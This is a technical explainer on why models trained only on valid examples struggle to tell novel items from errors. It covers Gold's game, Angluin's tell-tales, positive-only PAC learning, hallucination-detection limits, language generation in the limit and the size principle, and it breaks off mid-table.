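# Telling novel data from mistakes when a model has seen only valid examples

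## What is learned from valid examples alone, and why do novelty and error look alike?

Self-supervised learning trains a machine-learning model on raw data, such as text or photographs, without human labels. The training procedure hides part of each item, and the model learns to predict the hidden part from the rest. Large language models are first trained this way. Nothing in the data is marked as wrong, so the trained model has trouble telling whether a new item is a mistake or is correct but missing from the data.

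Take two English sentences, and a corpus that contains neither:

- She sneezed the napkin off the table.
- She disappeared the napkin.

English speakers tend to accept the first sentence as playful but clear. They balk at the second because the normal wording is "She made the napkin disappear". Neither sentence appears in the corpus, but both verbs appear many times, and both sentence patterns appear with other verbs ("She swept the napkin off the table", "She hid the napkin"). It is therefore not obvious what in the data could separate the two.

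The corpus has to be imaginary because the napkin sentence already appears in real text. The linguist Adele Goldberg made it famous in 1995, and linguists have quoted it often since. *Conventional combinations in pockets of productivity* (2014) counts thousands of Google hits, with Frank, Sally or the baby as the one who sneezes. "Disappear" isn't a perfectly clean case either, since people write of regimes disappearing their opponents.

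Still, speakers rate creative sentences as more natural than anomalous ones. In *How to Sneeze a Napkin off the Table*, Ungerer, Antal and de Almeida (2026) had 21 native speakers rate sentences for naturalness from 1 to 5. Ordinary sentences ("Frank pushed his napkin off the table") got a median of 5, creative ones like the sneezing sentence got 3, and anomalous ones ("Frank arrived his napkin off the table") got 1.5. In *Judgment evidence for statistical preemption*, Robenalt and Goldberg (2015) collected ratings from 108 speakers for verbs in patterns that made up less than 0.12% of each verb's uses in a 450-million-word corpus. On a five-point scale, unusual sentences with no obvious better wording ("The lifeguard backstroked the children to shore") scored about 1.2 points below familiar sentences, while those with an obvious rival wording ("The magician disappeared the rabbit") scored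 about 3.0 points below. The researchers acknowledge that the way they sorted the sentences probably widens that gap somewhat, but speakers plainly do not treat all near-absent sentences alike. Wang, Shi and Misra (2026) note in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* that children learn to drop errors of the "disappeared" kind with little explicit correction.

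### Learning by prediction

In self-supervised learning the data supplies its own targets. Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, set out the two standard versions for text. The first is next-word prediction. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, written θ, to make this quantity as small as possible:

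$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{x \in D}\;\sum_{i} \log \Pr\nolimits_{\theta}(x_{i+1} \mid x_0, \dots, x_i)$$

The loss is calculated by taking the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token at each position in every text *x* in the training set *D*, adding up these logarithms, and flipping the sign. A token given probability 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss, and one given 0.01 adds about 4.6. Minimising the loss means choosing the parameters that make the observed text as probable as possible.

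The second version is masked prediction. The procedure might blank out "early" and "worm" in "The early bird catches the worm", and the model then predicts both from the remaining words on either side. The loss has the same form but sums only over the blanked positions. With images, the blanks are patches of the picture.

Every term in these sums belongs to something that somebody wrote, so "She disappeared the napkin" and the sneezing sentence have no terms. The loss has no separate term that lowers the probability of errors. Raising the probability of "worm" does lower that of every other word, because the probabilities at each position must add up to one. But this lowers "beetle" along with "of", and "The early bird catches the beetle" is correct English, so the drop alone isn't evidence that a word is wrong. How far each alternative falls depends on the rest of the corpus and on how the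 model generalises from it.

### Valid, novel and wrong

Let *X* be the set of all items that might come up, such as all plausible strings of text. The valid set *V* is the part of *X* that is correct or acceptable, whether or not anyone has produced it yet. An error is anything in *X* outside *V*. The training distribution *p* gives the probability of each item appearing in the training data. A positive example is an observed item that the learner takes to be valid, and a negative example is an item explicitly marked as invalid. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) divides plausible strings into valid ones and errors in this way, and assumes that the training distribution gives errors zero probability.

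An item with probability zero is not necessarily an error. *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models* (Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) also assumes that errors have probability zero, but it explicitly allows for valid items with probability zero. These may include novelties, which are valid items unlike those in the training data. Such novelties and errors look alike because neither occurs in the training data.

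Real corpora contain many mistakes, so assuming clean data is an idealisation that favours the model. Kalai and colleagues expect error rates to be even higher with realistic data, and a difficulty that arises with clean data will remain when the data is worse.

The last term is inductive bias, the assumptions that lead a learner to prefer one generalisation over others that fit the data equally well. Every learner has some. Without any, a learner could memorise its examples but would have no basis for generalising to new ones.

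### The two-worlds argument

Suppose an item *u* does not occur in the training data *S*. Imagine two worlds that are identical except that *u* is valid in world A and an error in world B. People in both worlds happen to produce *S*.

1. Training is a procedure. It takes in the data, an architecture, a loss and some random numbers, and it returns a model. All of these are the same in A and B, so the resulting model is the same.
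2. Any test of *u* that relies only on this model gives the same verdict in both worlds. The test might compare the model's probability for *u* with a threshold, put the question to the model directly, or inspect its internal activations.
3. The truth about *u* differs between the worlds, so the verdict is wrong in one of them.
4. Suppose the verdict is right in the actual world. The data alone cannot explain why, because the same data sits in the other world next to the same verdict, which is wrong there. Part of the credit belongs to assumptions that came from elsewhere, that is, to inductive bias.

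Randomizing the detector's decision does not help. If a detector accepts *u* with probability *q*, it errs with probability 1 − *q* in world A and *q* in world B. These probabilities add up to one, so in at least one world the detector errs at least half the time.

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, model the problem with a list of candidate languages and treat each language as a world that determines which statements are accurate. The learner sees only items from the true language and never gets feedback on its guesses. The researchers think pretraining, the first, self-supervised stage of building a language model, works largely this way.

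One of their toy examples shows how an assumption can change what a learner can conclude from the same data. The candidate worlds are "all multiples of 1", "all multiples of 2", "all multiples of 3" and so on. If the data so far is 4, 8, 12, only the multiples of 1, of 2 and of 4 survive. The number 16 is valid in all three worlds, so a learner that has the list of candidates can accept 16 without having seen it. The number 6 is valid in the first two and an error in the third. The number 7 is valid only in the multiples of 1, but no positive example can ever rule that world out. If that world is removed from the list, 7 becomes a certain error with the same three data points.

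*Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) uses the learning-theory terms "version space" for the candidates that fit the data and "closure" for the items that all of those candidates share. In the example, the closure is the multiples of 4. The data and assumptions together imply that every item in the closure is valid, but for any item outside it, at least one candidate in the version space excludes that item.

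The napkin sentences pose the same problem. A cautious learner, which accepts a verb only in patterns where it has already seen that verb, correctly rejects "disappeared" but also wrongly rejects "sneezed". A generous learner, which accepts any verb in any familiar pattern, correctly accepts "sneezed" but wrongly accepts "disappeared" and "arrived his napkin off the table" too. Both learners fit the corpus perfectly. To judge both sentences correctly, a learner needs a subtler bias, perhaps one sensitive to whether sneezing can move a napkin, or to whether speakers already have a standard way to express the same meaning.

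For some items, no bias helps. Kalai and colleagues give the example of birthdays. If the corpus never mentions a certain person's birthday, one date is right and 364 are wrong, all in the same form and with no pattern to distinguish the right one. The argument therefore applies more strongly to arbitrary facts, which have almost no structure for a good bias to exploit, than to grammar, which has a great deal.

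Labelled data doesn't settle unseen items either, since finite experience never strictly implies anything about the next case, as philosophers have known since Hume. This limit doesn't prove that models fail, and a learner with a suitable bias may be right nearly all the time. But learning from positive examples alone has an extra handicap. The rule "accept everything" makes no mistakes on the training data, or on any amount of fresh data of the same kind, because all of that data is valid. Negative examples would show at once that the rule is wrong and let the learner estimate how often it accepts errors, which positive examples alone can't do. Ben-David and colleagues write that positive samples identify points that must be positive but give no information about the negative region. They also recall a remark by Leslie Valiant, a founder of the theory of machine learning, that it may be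 reasonable to discuss how the attributes of elephants are distributed, but perhaps not those of non-elephants.

A better objection is to the stipulation that both worlds produce the same data. If *u* were valid, somebody would probably have said it, so its absence from a huge corpus may be evidence against it. But this inference relies on an assumption about how the data came about, namely that valid examples like *u* tend to appear, and that assumption is unreliable for facts such as the birthdays of obscure people.

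### Rare, out-of-distribution, invalid, uncertain

Discussions of this problem often run together four properties that a new item may have. It may be rare, meaning that it has low probability under the training distribution. It may be out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that it comes from some other distribution. It may be invalid. Or the model may be uncertain about it, spreading its probability over several answers. Each of these can occur without the other three:

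| Item | Rare | OOD | Invalid | Model uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sum 48,271 + 1 = 48,272, in a corpus full of sums | yes | no | no | no |
| An ordinary photo of a black cat, from a shelter that takes only black cats | no | yes | no | no |
| The claim that people use only a tenth of their brains | no | no | yes | no |
| The word "salad" after "She ordered a" | no | no | no | yes |

A model that has learned to add can handle the sum even if it never appeared in exactly that form. Whether the cat photograph is out-of-distribution depends on where it came from, and the same photograph could have appeared in a training set with cats of every colour. The brain myth example requires a real corpus, because in the idealised, error-free one every error has probability zero. People constantly repeat the myth in ordinary prose, so a model that predicts real text well may complete the sentence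 with confidence. "She ordered a" has hundreds of good continuations, so a good model should spread its probability over them.

Even with clean data, an error may not look unusual. Hanneke and colleagues imagine a model that learns from mathematics journals and generates articles in the right style but without valid proofs. They point out that without negative feedback, it may be hard for the model to detect the difference. A classifier can also be confident about an input that belongs to none of its classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained to tell cars from trucks that is shown a picture of a dog. If the dog shares the features that separate trucks from cars, the classifier may confidently answer "truck".

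Out-of-distribution (OOD) items come in two kinds. In covariate shift, inputs look different but the right answer stays the same, as when a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs is given a cartoon of a cat. In semantic shift, the input belongs to none of the model's categories, as when the same classifier is given a photograph of an airplane. A good system should classify the cartoon and decline to classify the airplane, but a detector that only measures difference from the training data would flag both. The airplane picture is also a perfectly good photograph, and the only error would be labeling it "cat" or "dog", so whether an item is valid always depends on what it is being used for.

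For most language models in use, learning from valid examples alone is only one stage of training. After pretraining, developers also fine-tune them on labelled examples and on human judgements of which answers are better.

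## Can any learner find the line between valid and invalid from valid examples alone?

The two-worlds argument concerned a fixed set of data and one unseen item. A learner that keeps receiving examples is better off, because an item it hasn't seen yet may appear later. In *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967), the computer scientist E. Mark Gold asked what a learner could achieve if the valid examples never stopped coming. Gold was partly interested in how children learn to speak, according to *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007). The mathematics applies to valid sets of any kind.

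### Gold's game

A learner plays against an adversary, an opponent who makes things as hard as the rules allow.

1. Both players know a list of candidate valid sets, *L*₁, *L*₂, *L*₃ and so on, which may be infinite.
2. The adversary secretly picks one of them, *K*.
3. At each step the adversary shows the learner one member of *K*. The order is free and repeats are fine, but every member of *K* must appear sooner or later.
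4. After each example the learner names a candidate. Nobody tells the learner whether the guess is right.

A learner identifies *K* in the limit if, after finitely many steps, it names *K* and never changes its guess again. It doesn't have to detect that it has succeeded. A collection of candidates is identifiable if a single learner can identify every *K* in the collection in the limit, whatever the order of the examples. The definition has to be about collections because any single set can be learned trivially by always naming that set.

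If a guess leaves out a valid item, that item eventually appears and refutes it. But if the guess contains all of *K* plus some errors, every example the adversary shows fits it, so nothing refutes it. Learning theorists call this mistake over-generalisation. Gold proved that it makes every learner fail on some quite simple collections, such as the regular languages, which are the sets of strings that a machine with fixed, finite memory can recognise.

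The obvious defence is to guess small and expand only when an example forces it. Whether this works depends on the list. In *Inductive Inference of Formal Languages from Positive Data* (1980), Dana Angluin found the exact condition. A tell-tale for a candidate *L* is a finite set *T* of members of *L* such that no candidate containing *T* is a proper subset of *L*. Once all of *T* has appeared, guessing *L* can't be an over-generalisation, because *K* contains *T* and so cannot be a smaller set inside *L*. Angluin's theorem is that a collection is identifiable exactly when every candidate in it has a tell-tale. (If the learner has to be a computer program, some procedure must also be able to list the tell-tales.)

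Tell-tales are enough for a learner that always names the first candidate on the list that contains every example so far and whose tell-tale has appeared in full. A candidate that lacks some element of *K* drops out when that element appears. A candidate strictly larger than *K* never qualifies, because its tell-tale would have to lie inside *K*, and the definition forbids any smaller candidate from containing that tell-tale. Only finitely many candidates come before *K*, so the learner settles on it.

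For the other direction, suppose a learner wins on *L*. Then there must be some finite run of examples from *L* after which the learner keeps guessing *L*, whatever further examples from *L* it sees. Otherwise the adversary could keep moving the learner off *L* forever while still showing it every member of *L*. The examples in that run form a tell-tale. If a smaller candidate inside *L* contained all of them, the adversary could show the same run and continue with only members of the smaller set, and the learner would wrongly keep guessing *L*.

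### Two collections of numbers

In the earlier example of the multiples of an unknown number, 12 alone is a tell-tale for the multiples of 12. Any candidate containing 12 consists of the multiples of a divisor of 12, so it includes all the multiples of 12. The same argument holds for any other number, so every candidate has a one-element tell-tale.

The learner wins by guessing the multiples of the greatest common divisor of the examples so far. Its guess is "multiples of 12" after seeing 12, "multiples of 6" after then seeing 18, and "multiples of 2" after then seeing 8. Each change at least halves the divisor, so a learner whose first example is 12 can change its guess at most three times. The learner never has to rule out "multiples of 1", because it moves to a larger set only when an example falls outside its current guess.

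In the second collection, one candidate is the set of all positive whole numbers, and for each number *x* another candidate is everything except *x*, so at most one number is invalid. No learner can identify this collection, although it looks easier than the multiples. The set of all numbers has no tell-tale, because any finite sample omits some number *x*, and "everything except *x*" contains the whole sample but is smaller than the set of all numbers.

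The adversary can exploit this by showing 2, 3, 4 and so on while holding back 1. If 1 really is the exception, the learner must eventually name it or lose. Once the learner does, the adversary shows 1 and then holds back the next unseen number until the learner names that one. If this goes on forever, every number appears, so the true answer is "no exception", and the learner has changed its answer infinitely often.

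The problem becomes easy if we remove one candidate, the set of all numbers, so that there is exactly one exception. The learner can then guess the smallest number it hasn't seen. Every number below the exception eventually appears and the exception never does, so the guess settles on the exception. The examples are the same as before, and the only difference is that the learner now knows an exception exists.

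Many people have taken Gold's theorem to be the mathematical core of an argument about how children learn language, which Johnson (2004) describes in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*. The argument starts from the premise that, without negative information, something must keep children from settling on too broad a language. It concludes that this constraint is innate and specific to language. The theorem supports only the first step, that learning needs some restriction on the candidates or some help from the way the examples arrive. In the example of the multiples, the restriction leaves infinitely many candidates and has nothing to do with language. Gold's conditions are also strict, because the learner must succeed even if the examples arrive in an adversarial order, and it fails if it gets a single item wrong. Random sampling can make learning easier.

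### When nearly right is enough

Leslie Valiant's PAC model, short for "probably approximately correct", drops the demand for perfection. In the positive-only version, there is an unknown distribution *D* over all items, valid and invalid. The learner receives *n* independent draws from the valid part of *D* and outputs a rule *ĥ* for accepting or rejecting items. The test then uses fresh draws from the whole of *D*. With *h*\* as the true rule, the learner needs

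$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\big[\hat h(x) \neq h^*(x)\big] \le \varepsilon$$

with probability at least 1 − δ, for every *D* and every candidate valid set, and *n* may depend only on ε and δ. So the non-elephants of Valiant's remark count in the exam, though they never appear in the lessons.

The natural strategy is to accept only the closure of the sample, the items accepted by every candidate rule that fits the sample. This learner never accepts an error, but it may reject too many novelties. As Ben-David and colleagues recount, theorists have known since the late 1980s when it succeeds, and when it fails no other learner succeeds either. Success depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of rules is. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of dividing the points into accepted and rejected, some rule in the class makes exactly that division. The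 VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters, or infinite if there is no largest. A class is learnable from labelled examples exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Learning from positive examples alone also requires the class of all finite intersections of its rules to have finite VC dimension, and that class can be far more flexible than the original.

A learner can find the line from valid examples alone when the valid set is a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. Suppose a reading is valid when temperature and pulse both lie within unknown normal ranges. The VC dimension of such rectangles is 4, and the overlap of two of them is another rectangle or nothing, so intersections add no flexibility. The learner's guess is the closure of its sample, which is the smallest rectangle around it. Consider a strip along each side of the true rectangle that holds a fraction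 ε/4 of the valid readings. If the sample touches all four strips, the learner's rectangle misses at most a fraction ε of the valid readings. All *n* examples miss a given strip with probability at most e^(−εn/4), so (4/ε) ln(4/δ) examples are enough to touch all four with probability at least 1 − δ. For 5% error with 95% confidence, 351 examples are enough.

Half-planes, the regions on one side of a straight line, cannot be learned from valid examples alone, because their intersections have infinite VC dimension. Half-planes themselves have a VC dimension of only 3, which makes them one of the easiest classes to learn from labelled data. But their intersections include all convex polygons, and for any number of points on a circle, some convex polygon contains exactly the ones you choose.

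Suppose a million points lie on a circle, and the true half-plane excludes exactly one of them, *x*. Let *D* place half its probability on *x* and spread the rest evenly over the other points. After a thousand valid examples, at least 999,000 points are unseen. One of them is *x*, but the learner can't tell which. If it accepts all the unseen points, it is wrong about *x*, so its error is one half. If it rejects them all, it is wrong about nearly every valid point, so its error is almost one half. If it rejects only some of them, its error is still about one half when averaged over the possible positions of *x*. This is the single exception again, but here the learner fails even when approximate answers are allowed. With labelled draws from *D*, it would find *x* almost at once, since *x* makes up about half of them.

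Unlabelled draws from *D* would too, because *x* would fill half of that sample and never appear in the valid one. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, by Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025), generalises this. They describe earlier results as largely negative, with almost no interesting class learnable from positives alone. They add unlabelled samples from a reference distribution, which may differ from *D* but must give reasonable weight to any region where *D* does. Every class of finite VC dimension then becomes learnable, because the added samples give information about where the invalid items lie, even though none are labelled.

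The closure learner's answer usually isn't one of the candidates. For example, it draws a polygon around a sample of points from a half-plane. Learning theorists call a learner proper if it must answer with a candidate. This requirement doesn't change which classes are learnable in ordinary PAC learning, but it does when the learner sees only positives. Ben-David and colleagues determined in 2026 when proper learning is possible from positives alone.

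Suppose a club consists of Ann and exactly one other person, drawn from an unlimited population. If the sample shows only Ann, the closure is {Ann}, which isn't a candidate, so a proper learner has to name a second member without evidence. If it always names Bob, an adversary can make Bob a non-member who appears in half the test. If it instead picks a name at random from a list of a hundred, the adversary can't predict its choice, and it wrongly accepts any given person at most 1% of the time. Ben-David and colleagues generalise this with a condition called uniform exterior separability. For every tolerance η there must be a number *M* such that every possible sample has a list of *M* consistent candidates, with no item outside the closure in more than a fraction η of them. A class is properly learnable from positives exactly when it meets this condition and has finite VC dimension. They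 also prove that some classes, like the club, have a randomised proper learner but no deterministic one.

### Detecting a model's hallucinations

A detector only has to determine whether a model produces errors, whereas a learner has to name the valid set. Karbasi and colleagues add the detector's task to Gold's game. The adversary fixes both the valid set *K* and a set *G*, the outputs a language model can produce. The detector sees members of *K* one by one, can check whether any item belongs to *G* or to any candidate set, and after each step reports whether *G* lies entirely within *K*. It succeeds if its answer is eventually right and stays right. Karbasi and colleagues prove that a collection of candidate sets admits a successful detector exactly when the collection is identifiable, so detection is no easier than identification in this setting.

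The straightforward direction is building a detector from an identifier. At step *t*, the detector checks the first *t* items of the domain for any that are in *G* but not in the identifier's current guess for *K*. Once the identifier has settled on *K*, the detector finds a hallucination as soon as the search reaches it, and never raises an alarm if there is none.

The other direction turns a detector into an identifier. At step *t*, the identifier takes each of the first *t* candidates that contain all the examples so far. It hands each one to a copy of the detector as though it were the output of a language model, and names the first candidate that the detector passes. Now consider the candidates that come before *K* on the list:

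- If a candidate misses part of *K*, the examples eventually rule it out.
- If it contains *K* and more besides, the examples never rule it out, but the detector eventually flags it, because a model with those outputs would hallucinate.

From some point on, *K* always passes both tests. Only finitely many candidates come before *K*, so the identifier settles on it. The detector lets the identifier catch over-generalisation, which it could not do from positive examples alone.

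When the valid numbers are the multiples of some number, a detector can find the greatest common divisor of the examples and search *G* for anything it doesn't divide. No detector works when the valid numbers are all numbers with at most one exception. If *G* is the set of all numbers, the model hallucinates exactly when there is an exception, and no detector can determine from valid examples whether there is one.

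Karbasi and colleagues stress that they have given the detector clean data, unlimited computing power and unlimited time, so better engineering won't remove the obstacle. They are right, but being correct "in the limit" is an odd standard, and it demands almost nothing when there is only a single item to judge. The rule "call it an error until it has been seen" meets that standard. If the item is valid, it eventually appears, and the verdict is right from then on. If it is invalid, it never appears, and the verdict is always right. The rule works for every collection, identifiable or not, and for any finite set of outputs. But it is useless in practice, because it calls every new item an error until that item appears in the examples. The theorem is an obstacle only when *G* is infinite and no finite number of examples can show that all of its items are valid.

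So the theorem rules out a detector that is guaranteed to work for every valid set in a broad collection. Detectors may still work on the valid sets we care about, if the candidates can be restricted well enough. The theorem also doesn't show that a detector must get a particular sentence wrong, and for single sentences the two-worlds argument is the more relevant limit.

Karbasi and colleagues get their positive result by changing the game so that the adversary shows every item in the domain, valid or invalid, with a correct label. The detector waits for an item that is labeled "invalid" and belongs to *G*. If *G* contains any error, the adversary must show it at some finite step, and the detector then raises the alarm and never withdraws it. If *G* contains no error, the detector never raises the alarm. This works for every countable collection, meaning every collection whose members can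 be arranged in a list.

The procedure never uses the list of candidates, so it doesn't generalise. It is a lookup table that fills up over time. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10⁸⁰ strings of twenty words, and no group of annotators will label a noticeable share of them. Karbasi and colleagues take the theorem as theoretical support for training on human feedback. Their argument points in the right direction, but people supply a finite number of labels, some of them wrong, and the theorem gives no guarantee for that case. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many negative examples a detector needs and what happens when the labels are noisy.

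A learner can infer much more from labels when it also has a list of candidates. If every candidate excludes at most one number, the learner can infer from a single number labelled "invalid" that all the others are valid. How much it can infer from a few labels depends on the candidates, so labelled errors reduce the need for a good inductive bias but don't remove it.

### Producing novelties without finding the line

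Language models can produce new, valid sentences even though the boundary is so hard to learn. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) explains how this is possible by changing one rule of Gold's game. After each example, the learner outputs an item it hasn't yet seen instead of naming a candidate, and it wins if from some point on every output belongs to *K*. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that one method wins for every countable collection of infinite sets. Because all computer programs can be put in a list, such a collection could in principle include every infinite set that any program can recognise.

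A learner can produce new valid examples without finding the line between valid and invalid. Suppose every whole number is valid, with at most one exception, and the learner always outputs one more than the largest number it has seen. Once it has seen a number larger than the exception, if there is one, every output is new and valid. The learner never finds out whether an exception exists. It succeeds because it can choose which numbers to output, and its choices move past any exception.

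The closure doesn't help here because, for any finite sample, every unseen number might be the exception, so the closure contains only the sample. The learner has to output items that the data don't guarantee. To do this, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's general method considers the first *t* candidates at step *t* and discards those that conflict with the examples. Going through the rest in order, it keeps a candidate only if it is a subset of every earlier candidate consistent with the examples. The kept candidates form a chain in which each contains the next, and the method outputs an unseen member of the last one.

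Suppose the candidate sets are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on, the valid numbers are the even ones, and the first four examples are 4, 8, 12 and 16. The chain consists of the multiples of 1, of 2 and of 4, so the method outputs 20. Its working guess, the multiples of 4, is wrong, but 20 is valid. If 6 appears next, it rules out the multiples of 4, and the working guess becomes the even numbers.

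This method always succeeds eventually. Each candidate listed before *K* either contains *K* or lacks some member of it, and those that lack a member drop out when that member appears. There are finitely many of these, so *K* eventually joins the chain for good. Every later candidate in the chain is then a subset of *K*, so the last one is safe to draw from. The method never identifies which candidate is *K*. It avoids over-generalisation by erring towards sets that are too small.

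The method may lose breadth by moving to ever thinner subsets of *K*. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this to mode collapse, in which an image generator produces only a few kinds of picture. They asked whether any method could have both validity and breadth. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) showed that, for most collections, this is impossible for a large class of generators, including those that work by next-token prediction. They draw examples at random from *K* and say that a generator has breadth if the probability that it can produce every unseen member of *K* approaches one as the sample grows.

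The link to identification is clear when one can check whether the generator is able to produce a given item. A generator with full validity and full breadth can produce all the unseen valid items and no errors, so checking items against it would reveal the boundary of *K*. A learner can't find that boundary from positive examples alone if the collection isn't identifiable. Kalavasis and colleagues show that when negative examples are also available, validity and breadth are possible together for every countable collection.

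Later work suggests that a generator has to give up less breadth than it first appeared. Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei measured breadth as a density, the share of the valid set, counted along a fixed ordering, that the generator eventually produces. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) reports that Kleinberg and Wei found a method that reaches a density of one half for every countable collection, with only finitely many errors. No method can guarantee more, because the adversary can present the other half as examples, which then no longer count as new. So a generator can be both reliable and fairly broad. That still doesn't make it able to judge new items, because a judge can't choose which items it is given. Its success at generating doesn't establish whether a number it would never have produced is valid.

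Success in the limit also guarantees nothing about any fixed number of rounds. Li, Raman and Tewari (2026), in *No-Regret Language Generation*, consider the collection of all sets that omit only finitely many items. This collection is countable, so generation in the limit is possible. But for any generator and any number of rounds *T*, some valid set in the collection contains every example shown and excludes all *T* of the generator's outputs. They therefore ask for a bound on mistakes that holds for all valid sets at once and grows more slowly than the number of rounds, and no such bound exists for this collection.

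Other results from 2026 cover generators that may keep making errors forever, at a limited rate. Allowing this doesn't make generation possible for any more countable collections, since allowing finitely many errors is already enough for all of them. Panigrahi and colleagues show that it does for uncountable collections, which are too large to list. For any error rate above zero, such as 10%, some collection allows generation at that rate but not at a lower one. For another collection, the adversary can prevent any given generator from producing even one valid item.

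A generator can also cover more of the valid set if it is allowed to keep making errors. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) considers an adversary that permanently withholds part of the valid set, just as a real corpus leaves out some valid examples. If the adversary reveals almost nothing, the best known coverage guarantee for a generator that must eventually stop making errors falls towards zero. A generator that may keep making errors, at a frequency that shrinks to zero, can cover nearly the whole valid set. It receives no feedback on its outputs, so it can't identify which were errors.

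## Does the absence of an example count as evidence against it?

In Gold's game, the adversary can hold back a valid item for as long as it likes, so the learner can't infer anything from a gap in the data. Real data rarely comes from an adversary. If it is sampled randomly, an item that should have appeared by now but hasn't is suspect. People reason like this all the time. *Unsupervised Language Acquisition*, a thesis on how computers could learn grammar from raw text, gives the example of three-legged animals. We know there are none, although nobody ever told us so.

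Linguists call this kind of gap indirect negative evidence. Direct negative evidence would be a correction, such as a parent telling a child "we don't say that". *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) describes indirect evidence as requiring the learner to infer something from context or from which words occur together. Indirect negative evidence is the best reply to the pessimistic results of the last section, but how well it works depends on what the learner knows about how the examples were sampled.

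### The size principle

Suppose someone has a rule in mind that covers some of the numbers from 1 to 100, and draws examples at random from the numbers it covers. The examples are 10, 30, 60 and 80. "Multiples of ten" and "even numbers" both fit. In Gold's game no further multiple of ten could ever rule out "even numbers". But "multiples of ten" covers 10 numbers and "even numbers" covers 50, so the probabilities of drawing these four examples differ:

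$$\frac{P(\text{data} \mid \text{multiples of ten})}{P(\text{data} \mid \text{even numbers})} = \frac{(1/10)^4}{(1/50)^4} = 5^4 = 625$$

If the rule were "even numbers", it would be a strange coincidence that the examples included only multiples of ten and never numbers like 2, 14 or 36. Cognitive scientists call this the size principle. When examples are sampled at random, each one strengthens the case for rules that cover fewer numbers, provided they still fit the data. After four examples, a learner that initially considered "even numbers" ten times as likely as "multiples of ten" would favour "multiples of ten" by 62.5 to 1.

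A learner that uses the principle still needs inductive bias. The rule "10, 30, 60, 80 and nothing else" covers only four numbers, so the principle favors it over "multiples of ten" by a factor of 2.5⁴, or about 39. A learner avoids choosing that rule only if it assigns such an arbitrary rule a very low prior probability.

How the examples are sampled matters just as much. Suppose the numbers are drawn from a bag that holds only multiples of ten, and someone who knows the rule confirms that each is valid. Both rules now give the data the same probability, so the ratio falls from 625 to 1, even though the learner has seen the same four valid numbers.

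### What the learner must know about the sampling

In a 1969 Stanford thesis, the computer scientist James Horning proved that this kind of reasoning can identify a grammar from positive examples alone. Horning's candidates are probabilistic context-free grammars, which build sentences out of phrases and attach a probability to each way of doing so. Each candidate therefore predicts which sentences are possible and how often each should occur. The learner gives each grammar a prior probability and updates it as sentences arrive. If one of the candidates generates the sentences, independently of one another, then with probability one the learner settles on that grammar or on another that predicts the same frequencies. An over-general grammar assigns probability to sentences that never occur, which leaves less for the ones that do, so it falls further behind the correct grammar as examples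 accumulate.

Dana Angluin, who used tell-tales to settle the question for Gold's game, returned to it in a 1988 report on random examples. Angluin dropped the restriction to one type of grammar and instead assumed that a computer can approximate each candidate's sampling probabilities. In *Language Learning from Stochastic Input*, Kapur and Bilardi (1992) similarly assume that the learner can calculate a lower bound on the probability of each string in each candidate language.

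Such a bound is enough to solve the problem that no learner could solve in the last section, where the valid numbers are all the positive whole numbers with at most one exception. Suppose the learner knows that each valid number *n* has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ on every draw. If 5 is valid, it has at least a 1 in 32 chance of appearing on each draw, and the chance that it is still missing after 1,000 draws is below 2 in 100 trillion. If it is missing by then, the learner can safely name it as the exception. A valid 10 could still be missing with a probability of up to 38%, so the learner should wait before it judges 10. If the learner slowly raises the standard of evidence as the data grows, it can ensure that, with probability one, it wrongly names an exception only finitely many times. It then settles on the truth even when there is no exception.

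Without the bound, random sampling does not help here. In *Learning of Indexed Language Families from Stochastic Input*, Kapur and Bilardi show that if a learner must succeed whatever the sampling probabilities are, the collections it can learn with probability above one half are exactly those it could learn in Gold's game. An adversary that chooses the probabilities can make 5 so rare that it is effectively withheld. Similarly, Rossmanith (1999), in *Learning from Random Text*, shows that every set whose members a program can list is identifiable under one fixed sampling model, but that a learner loses this advantage if it has to cope with every model. This is also why Karbasi and colleagues can extend their impossibility result for hallucination detectors to randomly generated data.

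The most ambitious positive result, in Chater and Vitányi's (2007) *'Ideal learning' of natural language*, assumes only that the text is produced by some computer program fed with random coin flips. Their ideal learner predicts the next symbol using the programs that could have produced the text so far, favouring the shortest. If the learner gives a share Δ of its probability to symbols that can't occur at that point, its log-likelihood falls behind that of the true source by at least Δ on average, because only 1 − Δ is left for the possible symbols. But the learner can fall behind by no more than about 0.69*K* in total, where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program for the source. Its expected over-generalisation, added up over an endless text, is therefore finite.

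This theorem refutes the idea that learning from positive examples is logically impossible, but it is less useful as a guide to any actual learner. Chater and Vitányi acknowledge that no computer could carry out their learner's calculations, and they assume unlimited, error-free text. For a source that takes a million bits to describe, the bound allows a total error of 690,000, equivalent to putting all the probability on impossible symbols 690,000 times. The total also counts only situations that occur in the text, so a rare construction adds almost nothing to it, even if the learner gets it wrong.

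### How much a gap is worth

If a valid item has probability *q* on each draw, the chance that it is missing from *N* independent draws is

$$(1-q)^N \approx e^{-qN}$$

Invalid items never appear in clean data. An item's absence therefore multiplies the odds that it is invalid by e^(qN), where qN is the number of times we would expect it to appear if it were valid.

| Expected appearances (*qN*) | Chance that a valid item is missing | Factor against the item |
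|---|---|---|
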